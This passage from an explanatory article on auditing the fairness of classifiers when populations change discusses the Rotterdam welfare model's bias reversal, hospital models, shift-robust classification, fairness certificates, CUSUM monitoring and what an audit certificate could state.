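The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured bias with the "false positive share", the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in the group. This is neither the FPR nor the FNR. Lighthouse Reports gives several measures for the original model, from which the FNR can be calculated.

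| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| FNR | 56% | 41% |

An honest applicant without Dutch nationality had a 44% chance of being flagged, 18 points more than an honest Dutch applicant. The city's measure shows a gap of only 4 points, partly because the non-Dutch group in these data had fewer honest applicants.

The city's measure also depends on the base rate, since the false positive share equals the FPR multiplied by the share of honest applicants. In these data, 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were honest. If 93% of both groups were honest and the FPRs stayed the same, the false positive shares would be 24% and 41%. Moving from the old investigations to ordinary applicants could therefore widen the gap between the groups on this measure even if the model's error rates did not change.

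Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data and retrained the model. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among applications that warranted investigation, and did the reverse among those that did not. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal, but the gap in false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

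The entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, written before the pilot ended, reported that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the original model had wrongly flagged men 14% more often. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original model's bias. The number of investigations rose, and the chance that an investigation found a problem was barely higher than it had been with caseworkers.

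In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot, although Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for a population with fewer problem cases, but finds the new bias harder to explain. As the Gaussian example shows, a change that affects everyone equally can reverse a gap. The investigators' judgements, which determined which flags counted as wrong, may also have changed. Caseworkers without the model had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may have played a part.

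The case is limited evidence about the audit standard. The city never tried to equalise false negative or false positive rates. It ran the journalists' tests on its own computers because it could not legally share individual records, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. But the city did test for bias before deployment, and the result did not hold for three months of ordinary use.

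### Models that move to another hospital

Hospitals often buy a model that its developer tested elsewhere. Roy and colleagues cite a widely used commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it distinguished patients with sepsis from others much less well than the developer had reported, and it missed a large share of sepsis cases at the recommended threshold. The example shows a high overall FNR, but not what happened to the gap between groups.

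*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that are fair on data from one source stay fair on data from elsewhere. The models were trained on images from radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including six collections of chest X-rays, and groups were compared mainly by how often the models missed disease. Methods that stop a model from relying on signs of a patient's race, sex or age closed the gaps between groups on data from the original source. But the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. A hospital that chose a model by the developer's figures could therefore pick one that is less fair to its own patients than an alternative.

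### Rebuilding a classifier from a few new cases

A lender that moves into a new region may have only a few loan outcomes from there, so discarding its old records would leave it with little data. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) shows how a lender with a limit on its false positive rate can use both sets of data when repayers and defaulters both differ between the regions. Earlier methods required one of the two classes to stay the same.

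1. Using the new region's cases, list the classifiers that appear to meet the FPR limit there and have close to the lowest FNR.
2. From this list, keep those with the lowest FPR in the old region, without demanding an FPR below the limit. With few new cases, some classifiers on the list comply only by luck, and the old records can help to remove them.
3. Choose a classifier that is close to the best on FNR in both regions. If there is none, choose the one with the lowest FNR in the new region.

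Kalan and colleagues prove that this does about as well as using the new cases alone, even if the old data are misleading, and better if the old data are informative. The guarantee allows the FPR to exceed its limit by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of new defaulters. With 100 new defaulters, 1/√n is already 10 percentage points, before multiplying by a constant. Unless the old records help, the guarantee may allow an FPR of 20% or more when the limit is 10%.

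The method still needs i.i.d. data from the new region, including labelled cases of both classes. It also does not limit the gap between groups. A lender could swap the classes to limit the false negative rate, but an auditor would still have to check the gap in true positive rates using new cases.

### Guarding against the worst nearby population

Another approach requires no new data. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) proposes certifying the largest gap that could occur in any population close to the audited one. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance people's measurements would have to move to turn one population into the other. An auditor chooses a distance d, and the classifier passes if the gap is at most ε in every population within d of the audited one. The paper also shows how to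 compute this worst case and how to allow for the auditor having only a sample.

The certificate assumes that the group and outcome labels are correct and that nobody's label changes. It would therefore cover group b's shorter credit records, but not the economic upturn that turned defaulters into repayers. It also assumes fixed group sizes, which does no harm because the gap in true positive rates does not depend on them.

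The main difficulty is choosing the distance d. In the Gaussian example, the average for group b's repayers falls from 4 to 3. This is a distance of 0.25, because a quarter of the applicants move by 1, and it produces a gap of 23 points. But the worst population within a distance of 0.25 has a gap of nearly 80 points, and even within 0.01 the gap can reach 27. In the worst case, only the applicants nearest to the thresholds move. Repayers in group b drop just below their threshold, and repayers in group a rise just above theirs.

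This is a reasonable model of people who know the threshold and try to cross it, but ordinary changes in a population are rarely so precisely targeted. A lender could pass such a test only with a very small d, which would exclude the changes a regulator is most likely to worry about. Taturyan and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only changes in the mix of groups, so their guarantee is much tighter but covers fewer kinds of change.

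### Monitoring after the audit

Instead of predicting changes, an auditor can watch for them. Roy and colleagues tested a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, on simulated hospital data. After every batch of 1,200 patients, the monitor measures the gap between patients who have commercial insurance and those who have Medicaid or no insurance. The gap here is the larger of the TPR difference and the FPR difference. If S is the latest gap, μ the average gap in eight batches at the start, and κ a small allowance of half a percentage point, the monitor updates a running total C by the rule

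new C = max(0, old C + S − μ − κ),

and raises an alarm when C reaches a set level. Suppose the gap is normally 20 points and rises to 26.5. The total then grows by 6 points per batch, and an alarm level of 31 points takes six batches, or 7,200 patients. Because the total never falls below zero, a long period of good results does not delay the alarm.

The researchers ran 48 simulations, with 16 diseases and three artificial patient populations. From the 20th batch on, they made the model miss more and more sick patients in the disadvantaged group. They set the alarm level at 4, 6 or 8 times the normal variation in the gap.

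| Alarm level | Changes detected, out of 48 | Average delay (batches) | False alarms | Batches per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

At the middle setting, the monitor took an average of 3,000 patients to detect a change, missed 8 of the 48 changes, and raised a false alarm about once every 25,000 patients. The average delay excludes the missed changes, so it makes the strict settings look faster than they are.

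All 27 false alarms at the middle alarm level came from one of the three populations, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that an alarm level that suits one population may not suit another. A hospital would have to set the level using its own patients and reset it when its patient population changes, which is when it most needs the monitor to work. The results come entirely from simulated data with one kind of change, so performance on real data could be better or worse.

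Monitoring also requires true outcomes for every batch. A hospital may learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a lender would usually wait longer for outcomes than the delay in the table.

### What a certificate could state

None of these methods makes an audit valid for every future population. An auditor could instead write a certificate that names the population and the period, lists the changes that would not affect the result, and sets the conditions for renewal. A lender's certificate might contain these entries.

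| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | People who applied online for a personal loan in two named regions |
| Period | Applications from January to June 2025 |
| Outcome | No payment more than 90 days late within 18 months |
| Result | FNR below 15% in each group and a TPR gap below 5 points, with at most a 5% chance of a false certificate |
| Tolerated changes | Any default rate and any mix of groups, provided that creditworthy applicants in each group look the same as before |
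| Early renewal | A new model, threshold or data supplier, a new region or sales channel, or a fall of more than a tenth of a standard deviation in any group's average score |
| Expiry | 12 months after issue |

The outcome takes 18 months to observe, so the auditor could not issue this certificate before the end of December 2026. By then, the newest applicants in the audit data would have applied 18 months earlier. The lender could shorten the wait by using an earlier sign of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first six months, but the certificate would then cover a different outcome.

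The guarantee holds for any mix of groups only because the auditor tested each group separately. If the auditor had certified only an overall FNR below 15%, growth in the group with the higher rate could push the lender over the limit. Publishing each group's FNR also lets a regulator recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix changes.

The tolerable change in scores depends on how far the lender's FNR is below its limit. Suppose the scores of a group's creditworthy applicants follow a bell curve and the lender rejects 10% of them. Their average score can fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation before the FNR reaches 15%. If the lender rejects 13%, it can fall by less than a tenth. The lender cannot observe this average because it doesn't know which rejected applicants are creditworthy. It can track the average score of all applicants from the day they apply. But that average also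 moves with the default rate, so a fall should lead to a new audit rather than an automatic failure.

The expiry date guards against changes that the scores do not reveal, such as an economic upturn that makes more rejected applicants creditworthy. A shorter validity period would catch these changes sooner, but every renewal needs hundreds of new outcomes per group. A lender could extend its certificate by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject each month, which would give the auditor evidence of such changes before the next full audit.
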